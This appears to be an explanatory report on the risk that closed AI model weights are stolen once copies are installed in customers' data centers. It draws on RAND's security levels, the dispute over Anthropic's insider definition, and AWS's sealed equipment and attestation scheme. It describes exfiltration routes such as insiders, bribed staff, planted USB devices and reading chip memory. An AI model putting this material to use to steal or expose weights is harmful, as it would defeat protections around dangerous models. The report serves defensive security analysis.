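# Theft risk from installing copies of closed AI models at many customer sites

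## Closed models on customers' premises and who can reach the weights

Large AI models such as Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's GPT series consist mainly of weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone with the weights and suitable hardware can run the model and alter it. Some developers release open-weight models, whose weights anyone may download. Others offer closed models, keeping the weights secret and selling access over the internet, so that customers send requests and receive only the answers. Until recently, the weights of a leading closed model usually stayed on computers controlled by the developer or a partner cloud company. Since 2025, developers have begun to allow copies in customers' own data centers, where the customer, or licensee, controls the building and employs many of the people in it.

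### What a thief gets

The weights of a leading model fit in a single file. Jason Clinton, Anthropic's chief information security officer, told the technology news site VentureBeat in late 2023 that he spent almost half his time thinking about how to protect "that one file", which took up terabytes.

The weights file is valuable because it holds the product of nearly everything expensive in AI development. RAND (2024), an American policy research organization, cites reported training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief avoids that cost and needs only the model's architecture, which is the layout of the network that the weights fit into, and computing power to run the model. A thief may be able to infer the architecture from the weights, and RAND put the cost of computing power at less than half a cent per thousand tokens, or roughly 750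 words. These prices are from an earlier generation of models, but theft is attractive because running a model costs so much less than making one.

A thief also escapes the developer's supervision. A developer that serves a model over the internet can block dangerous requests, look for patterns of misuse and suspend accounts. It can't do any of this with a copy on someone else's computer, and the thief can retrain that copy to remove its refusals.

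The developer also cannot get a stolen model back. If police find a stolen file, they have found one copy and cannot tell how many others exist. RAND points out that guarding particular copies of a model has no value once the developer has made it public. The same is true once a thief posts the weights online.

The thief may not need the whole file. Engineers routinely shrink models by rounding each weight to four bits, and RAND says the smaller versions still perform decently. Many models also divide their weights among partly separate "experts", so a portion of the file, perhaps a quarter, might be enough to provide dangerous capabilities. RAND therefore advises security teams to assume that the effective size of the weights is at most a tenth of their size in memory.

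Every copy of a given model contains the same weights, so a thief who steals one copy has the whole model. A developer that installs copies at fifty customer sites therefore has to keep all fifty safe.

### Copies, sites and security domains

Extra copies of a model's weights add little theft risk when they all sit in the same security domain, which is a set of systems and people that are under one security program and tend to fail together. A cloud company that serves a popular model may load the weights onto a thousand servers. Those servers form a single security domain if one security team watches all of them and they share the same physical access controls and login system. An intruder who takes over the login system can probably reach any of the thousand, and an intruder who cannot will get little help from one more server.

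Two licensees with one server each may pose a greater risk of theft than a single site with a thousand servers. A site is one customer location with its own building, staff and network, so each site's security can fail for its own reasons. An intruder who fails to break into a bank can try a ministry next.

RAND draws the boundary similarly. Its stricter rules apply to "protected setups", each of which may contain a copy of the weights. A setup can be one device or an entire data center, depending on where the defenders place their line of defense, so the useful count is the number of these lines.

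Real installations do not always divide so neatly into separate domains. Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud division, will install equipment that several organizations share. Amazon's *AWS and Anthropic extend partnership to help even more organizations* (2026) gives the example of government agencies in a national AI program, which would put one site within reach of people from many employers. Separate sites can also share a weakness if they run the same vendor's hardware and software. Such sites are separate domains in terms of physical access and staff, but closer to a single domain if there is a flaw in the software they share.

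In 2024 RAND called for developers to bring all copies of the weights into a limited number of monitored systems, because many other protections depend on that step. At a somewhat higher standard of security, it recommended keeping the weights in a few centrally managed locations and requiring several people, including a senior executive such as the chief information security officer, to approve setting up a full copy in a new data center. RAND also warned about additional copies that are guarded less carefully than the main one, such as backups and forgotten research files. A customer installation is a deliberate copy made under contract, so the developer should at least have a record of it, but it still puts the weights in another location, contrary to RAND's advice to centralize them.

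### From one outside host to customers' buildings

In October 2023, shortly before an international AI safety summit in Britain, OpenAI said that it did not distribute the weights of its proprietary and unreleased models "outside of OpenAI and our technology partner Microsoft", according to VentureBeat. Everyone else had to use the most capable models over the internet, so that the weights remained under control.

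Google brought a closed model to customers' premises before its main American rivals did. In April 2025, the head of its on-premises cloud business announced that Gemini models would come to Google Distributed Cloud, a managed system that runs at the customer's location and ranges from a single server to hundreds of racks (Shirodkar, 2025). Customers could buy the hardware from Google or through other channels. By August, Gemini was generally available in a version with no outside network connection, while the connected version was still in preview (SiliconANGLE, *Gemini AI lands on Google Distributed Cloud for secure on-premises adoption*, 2025). Early customers included three Singapore government bodies and the Japanese telecommunications company KDDI (SC Media, *Google brings Gemini AI to on-premises data centers*).

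Google has since begun offering Gemini on customers' premises. Google Cloud's product documentation, *Google Distributed Cloud*, describes the connected version as hardware that Google manages inside the customer's data center, with Gemini ready to deploy on it. In April 2026, the cloud provider Cirrascale announced through Business Wire that it would offer Gemini on Google Distributed Cloud, with or without an outside connection. This arrangement places another company and its staff between the developer and the licensee.

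Anthropic and OpenAI followed, both through AWS. OpenAI had already ended its exclusive reliance on Microsoft. On December 1, OpenAI (2026) reported that its models had been running on Bedrock, Amazon's service for renting AI models, for less than six months. The next day, Amazon announced that Claude was available inside customers' data centers for the first time. Business Quarter's *AWS expands on-premises enterprise AI capabilities* (2026) says the offer covers proprietary models from both Anthropic and OpenAI. AWS's product page also lists both developers but doesn't name the OpenAI models. This leaves some doubt about whether OpenAI's closed models are included, because OpenAI also publishes a few open-weight models, which a thief would gain nothing by stealing since their weights are already public.

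Demand comes from organizations that must keep their data on site. Amazon mentions public bodies, heavily regulated industries and customers in countries with strict data laws. The hardware executive Bryan Cantrill, interviewed in *Model plane shifts on-prem as agentic AI favors owning compute* (Knight, 2026), says the wish to keep data on site also draws companies to open-weight models.

It is harder to say how many closed models are already installed in customers' buildings. Amazon lists the Turkish bank Akbank, the Brazilian oil company Petrobras and the legal software company Forlex as organizations "looking to bring" Claude on-premises, but Wheatley (2026), in *AWS and Anthropic bring frontier AI to customers' on-premises environments*, writes that Akbank already uses it there. AWS estimates, according to Business Quarter, that an installation takes three to six months once the customer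 has handed over a finished data center, so most of the installations that follow from the December announcement will probably be completed in 2027.

### Three forms of installation

In a customer-run installation, the licensee's own staff operate the machines that hold the weights. The developer delivers the model with a license and perhaps some technical protection, then depends largely on the licensee's security. This arrangement fits RAND's definition of on-premises deployment, in which a separate organization runs the model independently.

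In a vendor-run installation, the developer or a cloud company controls the machines, even though they stand in the licensee's building. With AWS, for example, the licensee provides floor space, power and cooling, while AWS installs and operates the equipment, with safeguards that it says shut out even its own operators. According to Business Quarter, the site stays linked to a regional AWS data center for management. The vendor can use such a link to maintain and monitor the machines remotely, but an attacker who had broken into the vendor's management systems might try to use it too.

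A disconnected, or air-gapped, installation has no link to any outside network, so updates arrive on physical media or with a technician. The lack of a connection removes the easiest way to steal several terabytes of data. It also prevents the vendor from monitoring the machines remotely, so the developer may learn of a problem only when somebody visits or the licensee chooses to report it. Either the licensee or a vendor can operate a disconnected site.

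### The people who can reach the machines

The three forms differ mainly in what each group of people can do. The table shows disconnection as a change to one of the other two.

| People | Customer-run | Vendor-run | Effect of disconnection | What the developer can do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Licensee's administrators | Log in to the machines and operate them | Control the room, the power and the nearby network, but have no login | They must act from inside the building | Set contract terms; it cannot hire or dismiss them |
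| Licensee's contractors | Have whatever access the licensee grants | May enter the room or work on the nearby network | They must come in person | Ask the licensee to vet them |
| Building, cleaning and maintenance staff | May enter the room | May enter the room | None | Demand locks, cameras and escorts |
| Vendor's technicians | Visit occasionally for support | Service the machines on-site and remotely | They must come in person | Vet, watch and dismiss its own; rely on the cloud company for the rest |
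| Intruders in the licensee's network | Reach the machines with a stolen administrator login | Must still break into the vendor's system | They need a person or device to carry their code inside | Watch for them where it receives the logs |

The developer has the most control over its own technicians, because it chooses them, can monitor what they do and can revoke their access the same day. When a cloud company employs the technicians, the developer has to work through that company. RAND recommends requiring any supplier whose staff could reach sensitive material to match the developer's own security standard. The developer has less control over the licensee's employees. It can require background checks in the contract and cancel the contract if the licensee ignores them, but cancelling does not recover a file that someone has already copied.

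Developers also find it harder to watch people at a distance. RAND cites a US Department of Defense study of employees convicted of taking material out of their organizations. In almost 40 percent of the cases, people around them had noticed worrying behavior before the arrest. At a customer's site, an employee's colleagues work for the licensee, and they may not know whom to call at the developer or that the machine in the locked room holds anything worth stealing.

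RAND notes that an attacker can use any service that gets a person into the room, including cleaning and repairs, which are easy to overlook because they have nothing to do with computers. Encryption alone does not solve the problem. Someone who cannot read the disks can attach a device that waits until an authorized user unlocks them, and RAND found a USB cable on sale for $180 that gives an attacker remote control of the computer at the other end. At its third level of security and above, RAND wants the developer or a high-end security company to guard the data center, and expressly not the owner of the building. On a licensee's premises, that would mean the developer posting guards inside another organization's offices. Some licensees might agree to this for a separate hall, but a bank or an intelligence agency seems unlikely to agree to it for a few racks in an existing server room.

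Outsiders can also recruit people who already have access. RAND asked experts how likely various attackers were to succeed with bribery or persuasion against an average technology company with basic security. The experts put the chance at no more than 20 percent for amateurs and opportunists, and at 60 to 80 percent for the most capable attackers in the group that includes crime syndicates and industrial spies. Success here means getting closer to the weights, which falls well short of stealing them, and a careful licensee should do better than an average technology company. Still, the estimates suggest that giving another group access adds risk, even if all its members are honest today.

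Disconnecting a site from the internet helps most against remote intruders, but the separation is not always complete. One expert told RAND that automated tests detected about 300 unintended communications a year on classified government networks, which are supposed to have no contact with the internet. RAND also cites a count of 17 malware families that reached disconnected networks on USB devices over 15 years, all probably the work of states. These cases are stronger evidence that attackers can get into a disconnected site than that they can get the weights out, because moving terabytes out is harder than getting in.

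### RAND's five security levels

Developers need a way to compare how well different places are defended. RAND proposed five security levels for model weights, SL1 to SL5, after interviewing about thirty specialists from AI companies, the security industry and government. It defined each level by the strongest attacker a system at that level should be able to stop.

| Level | Attacker it should stop | Typical examples |
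|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Hobbyist hackers; mass attacks with no particular target |
| SL2 | Professional opportunists | Skilled individuals; capable groups making a moderate effort |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | Leading criminal hackers, industrial spies, disgruntled employees |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state hackers | Intelligence agencies and state-sponsored groups |
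| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | The few targets that such a state pursues hardest |

The step from SL2 to SL3 matters most for customers' sites because SL3 is the first level designed to protect against insiders, meaning people with legitimate access to the systems or rooms involved. SL2 offers no assurance against them, although RAND calls them one of the biggest risks to a system at that level. Under SL3, at most 20 people can copy the weights, and at most 50 have direct access to them on an isolated network. Everyone with access must undergo extensive screening every six months. Even authorized users may work with the weights only through software or in rooms that make it hard to carry them off. SL4 also bars third parties from any access to the weights or the protected setup around them.

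RAND wrote these measures mainly for AI developers to apply to their own organizations. It also considered on-premises deployment, but the measures fit a customer-run site poorly because the licensee is a third party, and its administrators have the kind of access that SL3 restricts and SL4 forbids. They fit a vendor-run site better, provided the equipment keeps the licensee's staff away from the weights.

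No one could reach SL5 in 2024, and RAND thought that doing so would probably require help from national security agencies. The experts disagreed sharply about the upper levels. Some believed that the SL3 measures would hold off any attacker, while others believed that no system could seriously hinder a determined major power. They also disagreed about how many people should have access to the weights. Some insisted that no model could be secure unless that number fell to the low tens, while others considered so deep a cut unnecessary or unworkable. If the stricter view is right, a few customer-run sites with a dozen administrators each would reach the limit, even without counting the developer's own engineers.

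## The view that the weakest site sets the security of the whole

The weakest-site claim is that a model is only as secure as the least secure site holding a copy, because a thief has no reason to attack a strong site when a weak one has the same file. If a developer guards its own data centers well but installs the model at a careless customer's site, it effectively has that customer's level of security, and spending more to protect the data centers does not help.

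The case for this view draws on RAND's advice from 2024 and on a public dispute in November 2025 about the cloud companies that host Claude. Neither was mainly about copies inside banks or ministries, so applying them there requires a further inference.

### Why RAND wants few copies and few people

RAND advises keeping all copies in a limited number of controlled, monitored systems. This makes sense because most defenses protect only the copies in one place. A log records who opened the weights only on the machines it covers, and a guard protects one building. RAND also suggests a server that lets out no more than 400 kilobytes an hour. At that rate, a thief would need about 28 years to remove a tenth of a one-terabyte model, and RAND tells defenders to count no more than that tenth as the model's effective size. But a thief can avoid the limit if another copy is kept on a machine without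 one.

This is why RAND warns about copies that are guarded less carefully than the main one. RAND adds that spending on one kind of defense does not make up for a gap in another. A developer with excellent software security can still lose the weights to someone who walks into the server room. The weakest-site view applies the same reasoning to locations, holding that strong security at one site does not make up for a gap at another.

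Similar reasoning supports cutting the number of people with access, because each of them could steal the model, and an outsider could steal their login or take over their laptop. RAND quotes the security researcher Mark Dowd as saying that against a persistent attacker "the attack surface is the vulnerability", meaning that the number of things an attacker can try matters more than any particular flaw. A developer can decide not to add a site without knowing in advance which flaws it would have.

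RAND says the number of people with access matters less if they can use the weights only through software that makes copying hard. But from SL3 upward, it recommends that the machines holding the weights do nothing else and that developers not share them with other organizations. It also says a developer that uses a cloud company should have a network reserved for sensitive data, such as the separate cloud that AWS runs for the US government. Commercial developers mostly rent space in ordinary cloud data centers, which is where the 2025 dispute began.

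### Habryka's argument about cloud companies

Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, started the dispute with *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* (2025). The RSP, or Responsible Scaling Policy, is Anthropic's voluntary policy of tying its safeguards to how dangerous its models could be. Habryka argued that an AI company's model weights are no more secure than the companies that host them. Claude was running in Amazon's and Google's data centers, and Anthropic had just announced that Microsoft would host it too. All three hosts also develop their own AI models, so he asked whether one of them could steal Claude.

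Habryka's first premise concerns what Anthropic had promised. The ASL-3 standard in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) covers, among other cases, models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic promised to make these models "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights". Those attackers included corporate espionage teams, criminal hackers, terrorist organizations and Anthropic's own employees. The promise excluded states that target Anthropic specifically, and about ten other groups with state-level resources that can build new attacks from unknown software flaws. Habryka argued that the cloud companies do not fit this exception, because a company that owns the building doesn't need an unknown flaw, and because the list would run to far more than ten if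 Amazon and Google counted as such groups.

The second premise is that the hosts have espionage teams able to do this. It is the weakest of the three because Habryka only guessed that there was a 50 percent chance that at least one of the companies has such a team.

The third premise is that the hosts have physical access. Habryka inferred from Claude's availability in many cloud regions that its weights sat in many ordinary data centers. He thought it unlikely that Anthropic had cameras there, or access logs that the host could not alter. A team acting on a senior executive's orders could change the logs, or redirect a new copy of the model to a machine of its choosing, and then read the weights from the machine's memory. It would have to succeed at only one data center. Habryka pointed out that Anthropic had published a paper on how to make this harder, and that most of its measures were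 not yet standard practice.

Habryka didn't think such a theft was likely. He put the chance at "something like 6%" that any of the three companies would consider an attempt worth the risk within the next year. This figure is also a guess, and it includes attempts that would fail. The entrepreneur Max Hodak replied that the chance of Microsoft having a team that attacks its own customers was about zero, because theft would be a felony and executives would go to prison. Habryka answered that Volkswagen's managers had cheated on emissions tests with less to gain.

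Habryka also described a situation in which theft might be profitable. In it, 30 percent of Microsoft's stock price depends on having the best model, stealing Claude raises the chance of having it by 10 percentage points, and the chance of detection is 10 percent. The expected gain is then 3 percent of the company's value, so theft is profitable only if detection would cost the company less than about 30 percent of its value. Hodak objected that executives facing prison do not reason this way. Neither cited a case of a cloud company stealing from a customer, so the 6 percent figure reflects only how worried one informed critic was.

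Habryka's main post was about hosts stealing the weights, but its postscript considered theft by outside attackers. He believed that Microsoft's data centers were substantially less secure than Amazon's or Google's, and that many attackers without the skills of a state might now be able to reach the weights, though he stressed that he was not confident of this. The postscript is the clearest example of the weakest-site claim, because in his view adding a third host made Claude easier to steal although nothing had changed at the other two. Compared with cloud companies, customers' sites carry a higher risk of one kind of theft and a lower risk of the other.

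### Anthropic's replies

Jason Clinton, by then Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, replied beneath the post. He wrote that Anthropic extended its ASL-3 protections to every deployment environment, including the cloud, and had made no exceptions for the hosts Habryka named. He added that he could not discuss specific partnerships.

In its May 2025 report on adopting ASL-3, Anthropic said that outside partners must have "equivalent security controls", including protections against insiders, audit logs, penetration tests and approval for access to deployed models. The report also lists attacks on cloud providers as a way to steal the weights, so Anthropic had considered that attackers might go through a host. But the report does not show that these controls would stop a host's own management, which may be able to switch some of them off.

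In version 2.2 of its policy, Anthropic committed to "document how all relevant models will meet the criteria above", even in a partner's environment with different safeguards. Anthropic therefore accepted part of the weakest-site argument, since the standard has to hold wherever a copy is. However, the clause does not limit the number of sites, so a developer could comply with three hundred hosts if each met the standard and the developer documented how.

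Habryka asked Clinton whether he meant that the hosts could not extract the weights even if a senior executive ordered it. Habryka agreed that, if so, Anthropic was keeping its promise, but he was skeptical with only Clinton's word for it. According to Habryka, Clinton replied in a brief email that a May 2025 policy change, which excluded "sophisticated insiders", dealt with the concern. Clinton's two answers are compatible, but the second makes the first less reassuring, because Anthropic may apply the same standard at every site without that standard covering a host's executives.

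Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic, wrote more directly that the attack Habryka described was out of scope because of the May change. He also doubted that cloud companies have teams whose job is to steal from partners, or that executives would approve such a theft unless AI became far more capable than it was then. He was mainly concerned about terrorists, and thought theft by a host would not add appreciably to that risk.

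### Who counts as an insider

The dispute now depended on a footnote in version 2.2, where Anthropic describes a basic insider as one with neither standing nor temporary access to "systems that process model weights". A sophisticated insider "has persistent access or can request time-limited access" to those systems. Anthropic promised robust controls against basic insiders, but put sophisticated insiders and any insider working for a state out of scope. It did not define "insider" itself, so it is unclear from the footnote whether an Amazon technician is one.

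Habryka took "insiders" to mean Anthropic's employees and, at most, its contractors. He argued that under a broader definition, Anthropic could send unencrypted weights to the head of a rival company and still keep its promise. Karnofsky also counted partners' staff, citing a definition from the US government's cybersecurity agency. He thought that people with authorized access pose similar problems wherever they work, and that a company has its own reasons to limit their number and vet them.

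Habryka estimated that 2,000 to 3,000 people counted as sophisticated insiders under Karnofsky's definition, while Habryka and others he had asked expected 50 to 100. These numbers are also guesses, since Habryka had no access to staff lists. Karnofsky replied that he did not believe thousands of people at Anthropic's partners had authorized access to the weights, and that Anthropic's own staff would outnumber the outsiders in this group.

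Karnofsky's reply revealed a second ambiguity, because the footnote refers to access to systems that process the weights, while he had been thinking of people with authorized access to the weights themselves. He said he had asked around and still wasn't sure why Anthropic had worded it that way. He understood Anthropic's promise to cover theft by data center workers who can touch the machines but have no authorization. He had the impression that Anthropic was highly protected against them, although he did not know all the details of how it had vetted its partners' controls.

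Habryka answered that this made his original post relevant again. He was worried about managers and executives who had physical access or could order it, few of whom would have authorization. He thought it unlikely that Anthropic was protected against them. The discussion ended with neither side persuaded.

Habryka has the better case on the wording. The footnote is attached to the words "internal employees" in the list of attackers. In its notes on the May change, Anthropic justified the exclusion partly by "the relatively small number of employees who might be capable of model theft". That reason makes little sense for a group that grows with every new host.

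The dispute over the actual danger is harder to settle. Clinton could not describe the protections, and Habryka inferred from industry norms that they were missing. One commenter objected that AWS designs its servers so that none of its own staff can reach customers' data. Habryka replied that a mildly sophisticated team with unlimited access to the hardware could still extract the weights from a typical rack. Another commenter pointed out that no longer counting many technical staff as threats would also weaken protection against ordinary criminals, who typically hack an insider and use that person's access. This objection seems right, and it applies to any site where the developer has excluded the staff in this way.

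Compliance is now mostly a historical question. The policy's third version took effect on February 24, 2026 (Anthropic, 2026), and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) separates the company's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. But any developer that installs weights on other people's premises still has to decide whose staff it will defend against.

### From three cloud companies to dozens of customers

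A bank or manufacturer has much less reason than a cloud company to steal a model. It doesn't sell AI models, and it can already use this one. Habryka made this point himself when he asked what Toyota would do with Claude's weights, since the likely thief is another AI laboratory or a large technology company. A licensee might still want to escape fees, remove the model's refusals or keep the model after the contract ends, but these motives are weaker than the chance to catch up with the leading developer.

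Licensees outnumber the cloud companies, though. If Habryka's 6 percent is divided equally among the three cloud companies, each has a 2 percent chance of making an attempt in a year. If each licensee were only a twentieth as likely to try, the chance that at least one of fifty would do so is still about 5 percent. These figures are only illustrative, but a weaker motive at each site would not necessarily make the overall danger smaller.

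Governments are an exception. A government may want a model that its supplier cannot withdraw, and its intelligence services may know how to copy one. It can also use force against a site on its own territory. RAND cites the 2021 coup in Myanmar, when the army sent soldiers to break into data centers across the country and they held employees at gunpoint if they resisted. Version 2.2 did not cover theft by a state that specifically targeted Anthropic, so a government licensee could be both the host and an attacker that the standard was not meant to stop.

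Most licensees are also less skilled than Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which build servers and employ specialists who know how to get data out of them. Few banks have anyone who could read a model's weights from the memory of a running machine. This makes theft by the licensee itself less likely, but it helps less against outsiders, who have their own skills and need only someone to give them access.

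Outside attackers are likely to find weaker networks at customer sites than at cloud companies. A cloud company's business depends on keeping its customers' systems secure, while a manufacturer's network was built to serve factories and offices. RAND cites a report that the WannaCry malware, which infected some 200,000 computers in 150 countries, reached 60 percent of manufacturing organizations and 40 percent of those in health care. These figures describe business networks in general, and a separate rack for an AI model could be much better protected.

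At a customer-run site, the developer also loses control of some of its best defenses. Anthropic requires any employee who needs the weights to use a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval. It has also begun to limit how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights. These measures depend on controlling the login system and the network, which the licensee controls at its own site. An intruder using a stolen administrator login might be able to turn the measures off.

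Past break-ins at the kinds of organization that now buy on-premises AI suggest that contractors give attackers more ways in. In RAND's examples, attackers posing as overnight cleaners at the London offices of the Japanese bank Sumitomo Mitsui planted devices that record typing. Hackers based in China entered the US government's personnel office with a login stolen from a subcontractor, and the breach affected tens of millions of security-clearance records. Cloud companies use contractors too, but the developer deals with only three cloud companies and can learn how each one works. With fifty licensees, it would have to trust each one's judgment about whom to let in.

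Auditing also becomes harder as the number of sites grows. At SL3, RAND calls for guards to sweep the premises for intruders about every hour and for unauthorized devices about every month. It also calls for a security team of at least two dozen people, or 5 percent of the organization's staff if that is more. A large cloud company can spread these costs over many customers, while a licensee would pay them to protect a few racks. The developer could inspect some sites and assume that the rest are similar, but a sample that shows what a typical site is like may well miss the worst one. Some licensees, such as intelligence agencies, may refuse inspections altogether.

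Licensees also have less reason than cloud companies to protect the weights. Karnofsky's case for treating partners' staff as insiders relied partly on a company's own interest in keeping that group small and vetted. A cloud company that lost Claude's weights would frighten its other customers. A bank has strong reasons to guard its clients' records, but the weights belong to another company, and if they were stolen, the bank might lose little beyond the contract.

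The disputed definition would have odd results at customers' sites. Fifty customer-run sites with a dozen administrators each would give 600 people access to systems that process the weights. If all of them counted as sophisticated insiders, the developer could keep adding sites without breaking its promise, because the standard would not cover the people most able to steal the model. Habryka's preferred remedy for the original dispute was an explicit exception for major cloud companies. With that exception, the standard would still cover customers' staff, and the developer would have to show that it was protected against them.

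Moving models into customers' buildings probably makes theft by the host less likely at each site, except where the host is a government, and makes theft by outsiders more likely. This supports the weakest-site claim for customer-run sites, because an outsider can choose which one to attack and developers publish some of their customers' names. The claim is less certain for vendor-run sites, where a bank's poor network and careless contractors matter only if an attacker who gets past them can also open the vendor's equipment.

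## The view that sealed, vendor-run equipment sets the level instead

A model may be safe even at a bank with careless security if nobody at the bank can get into the machine that holds it. Amazon's offer of Claude in customers' data centers depends on this idea. The licensee supplies only a room, electricity and cooling, so its own security matters little. An intruder who has taken over the bank's network still can't log in to the machine, and a bribed administrator has no password to sell. The vendor's equipment and staff set the level of security, and because they are much the same everywhere, a model is nearly as safe with the most careless licensee as with the most careful.

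If this view is right, a developer can add sites without adding administrators who could copy the weights. The evidence supports it much more strongly for network attacks than for attacks by someone with physical access to the equipment.

### What AWS installs and promises

AWS sells this equipment, a set of AI chips, network hardware and storage, under the name AI Factories. It introduced them in December 2025, according to Business Quarter, and added Claude a year later. AWS states that only its own staff may operate the equipment, in answers to customers' questions that it wrote before the Claude offer. A customer can ask that the local staff have a particular nationality or security clearance.

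Amazon promises that AWS runs each AI Factory to "the same security and operational standards used in AWS Regions", the groups of data centers that serve its ordinary cloud customers. AWS can apply the same standards to software and staff procedures, but hardly to the building. AWS decides who may enter a Region's data centers, whereas an AI Factory sits in space that the customer owns or, as AWS allows, leases from a co-location company, which houses equipment for many organizations. In leased space, the landlord's staff can also reach the room. AWS assesses each data center, but it mentions these assessments in support of its service-level agreements, which typically promise availability rather than protection against break-ins.

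Amazon also says that AWS meets "the security requirements set by Anthropic", but its summary of the deal does not list them. They may be the ASL-3 protections that Clinton said Anthropic extended to every deployment environment. *AWS вперше робить Anthropic Claude доступним локально* (Syzov, 2026), a Ukrainian report, adds that Amazon credits new hardware, Nitro v7, as one reason Anthropic allowed Claude on customers' premises. If so, Anthropic relied partly on hardware, not only on contracts and physical security.

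Nitro is the system of cards and software under every virtual server that AWS rents out. It handles networking and security so that the main processor can work only for the customer (Dotson, 2026, *AWS unveils Trainium3SR to bring faster inference*). AWS designed Nitro for what it calls Zero Operator Access. AWS says its staff cannot log in to a Nitro host, read its memory or open encrypted storage. Amazon says Nitro version 7 provides Zero Operator Access for NVIDIA's AI chips and Amazon's own Trainium chips. This matters for theft because a model's weights sit in the memory of those chips while the model runs.

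AWS has said more in public about Nitro v7's speed than about its security. In the keynote covered by *AWS re:Invent CEO Keynote* (Haranas, 2026), chief executive Matt Garman said that the card carries up to 1.6 terabits per second, four times as much as the previous version, but he spoke of security only in general terms. At that speed, a one-terabyte model could leave a machine in five seconds. The machines inside an AI Factory need that speed, so a limit on outgoing data like the one RAND suggested would have to apply where the AI Factory connects to other networks.

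### Whether the guarantee covers the weights

Zero Operator Access mainly protects the customer from the vendor. The "operator" is AWS, which promises to keep the customer's questions, files and answers hidden from itself. Wheatley likewise describes the guarantee as keeping customers' work out of reach of both AWS and Anthropic. But a developer worried about theft needs its model protected from anyone who might steal it, including the customer.

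Much of what keeps AWS staff away from customer data also protects the model's weights, though. A customer's question and the weights have to be in the same chips at the same time, so if AWS staff cannot enter a machine to read the question, they cannot enter it to copy the weights either. Bedrock runs models on software called Mantle, and AWS's *Exploring the zero operator access design of Mantle* says that AWS has left out every tool for logging in to it. Mantle accepts only signed updates, and the parts that handle model weights must also prove cryptographically which software they are running. However, the article's promise is about customer data, which it says no operator from AWS, the customer or the model's developer can reach.

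AWS mentions the weights directly in *Safely Releasing Frontier Models to Customers*, which credits Mantle with "industry-leading privacy and protection for model weights". This claim is about AWS's cloud service, where AWS controls the building, and it doesn't specify which attackers the protection should stop.

There is also little outside evidence. In *Claude on-premises*, the German writer Cornelißen (2026) looked for an independent check of Zero Operator Access and found none. Cornelißen also found no statement of who owns the weights in a customer's building, or that the customer could take them along. Cornelißen wrote for organizations that want to be independent of American suppliers, and complained that they would be bringing a cage into their own house while AWS and Anthropic kept the key, though Anthropic presumably wants that arrangement.

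The licensee's staff do have some access to the equipment, however. AWS lets customers run their own virtual servers in an AI Factory, train models there and share the facility with other organizations. A bank's programmers may therefore have legitimate logins to servers next to the ones running Claude. The software barrier between these servers is probably the best-tested part of the arrangement, because AWS uses it throughout its cloud to separate customers. An intruder who steals a programmer's login could read the bank's files and send questions to Claude, but should be no closer to copying it than any other cloud customer.

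Google's on-premises offer depends on more familiar chips, which researchers can buy and have successfully attacked. Google has said that its system supports confidential computing on Intel's processors and NVIDIA's AI chips, and like Amazon, it presented this mainly as protection for customers' data. Google also offers a disconnected version, but according to Cornelißen, neither AWS nor Anthropic has described a way to run Claude without a network connection.

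### How the equipment should protect a copy

Confidential computing keeps data encrypted in memory and hidden from whoever operates the machine. Chipmakers do this with a trusted execution environment, a protected area that the rest of the machine cannot read. Intel, AMD and NVIDIA all sell versions of it. According to *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses* (2025), all three companies give assurances that the data stays safe even if an attacker has taken over the server's operating system. The details vary by vendor, but protecting a model's weights usually takes five steps.

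The developer encrypts the weights before they leave its own systems. The site's disks hold only the encrypted file, which is several terabytes and cannot be read without the key.

The machine at the site must then pass a check called attestation. When it starts, it computes a short fingerprint of the software it has loaded and signs it with a secret key tied to the chip. A server run by the developer or vendor checks the signature against the chipmaker's records and the fingerprint against a list of approved software. If an administrator has installed an altered program that saves the weights to a disk, the fingerprint will not match.

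The server sends the key that decrypts the weights only after this check, in a form that only the approved machine can open. This gives the developer some control after delivery, because it can refuse to send the key again once a contract has ended, and the model will stop working at the next restart. Security depends heavily on which company runs the key server. If AWS runs it alone, the executives Habryka worried about could in principle have the key sent to a machine of their choosing. If Anthropic has to approve each release, they would also need to deceive Anthropic.

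The chip decrypts the weights internally and encrypts whatever it sends to separate memory modules. Someone who removes a module, or copies its contents with ordinary software, gets only encrypted data. AI chips keep most of their memory in the same package as the processor, which makes the memory harder to reach.

Finally, the vendor removes every way of logging in, as AWS says it has done with Mantle. Technicians can restart the machine, replace parts and install signed updates, but they cannot open a session to inspect what is on it.

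| Step | Whom it stops | Who remains |
|---|---|---|
| Encrypted delivery | Couriers, cleaners and building staff who take a disk; intruders who copy the file in transit | Anyone who obtains the key or can read a running machine |
| Attestation | Licensee's administrators and contractors who would install altered software | Anyone who can forge a chip's signature |
| Release of the key | A licensee who would start the model on another machine, or after the contract ends | Staff who control the key server |
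| Decryption inside the chip | Administrators and technicians who would copy the memory with ordinary software | People with special equipment and time alone with the machine |
| No operator login | Vendor's technicians; intruders with a stolen login | Engineers who write and sign the updates |

When all five steps work, two groups could still expose the weights. The first is the vendor's and developer's engineers who control the keys and updates. They could approve software that leaks the weights, by mistake or on purpose, and attestation would not catch it because the software would be on the approved list. Adding sites does not enlarge this group. The second is people who have physical access to a machine for long enough to extract the weights, and every new site adds some.

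Cost used to be another objection. Huang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, agreed that closed models need protection against theft on customers' premises but considered it too expensive to enclose a whole model. They proposed hiding only a few layers (the network's successive stages of calculation) and leaving the rest open for customers to adapt. To test this, they assumed a thief who had all the open layers, replaced the hidden ones with random numbers and trained the result on the model's answers. When they hid only the last layer of Meta's open-weight Llama 2, which has 70 billion parameters, the thief could recover nearly all of the model's abilities. Hiding the first two layers protected it about as well as hiding the entire model.

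This compromise still seems a bad trade-off for a leading closed model. The licensee would hold nearly all the weights in readable form, and the developer would have to hope that nobody could afford to reconstruct the rest. The imagined thief trained on about 51,000 examples, but a state could collect far more. Developers also need the compromise less now, because NVIDIA began shipping an AI chip with confidential computing in 2023, according to a timeline on the security blog Unmitigated Risk.

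### Physical attacks on the chips

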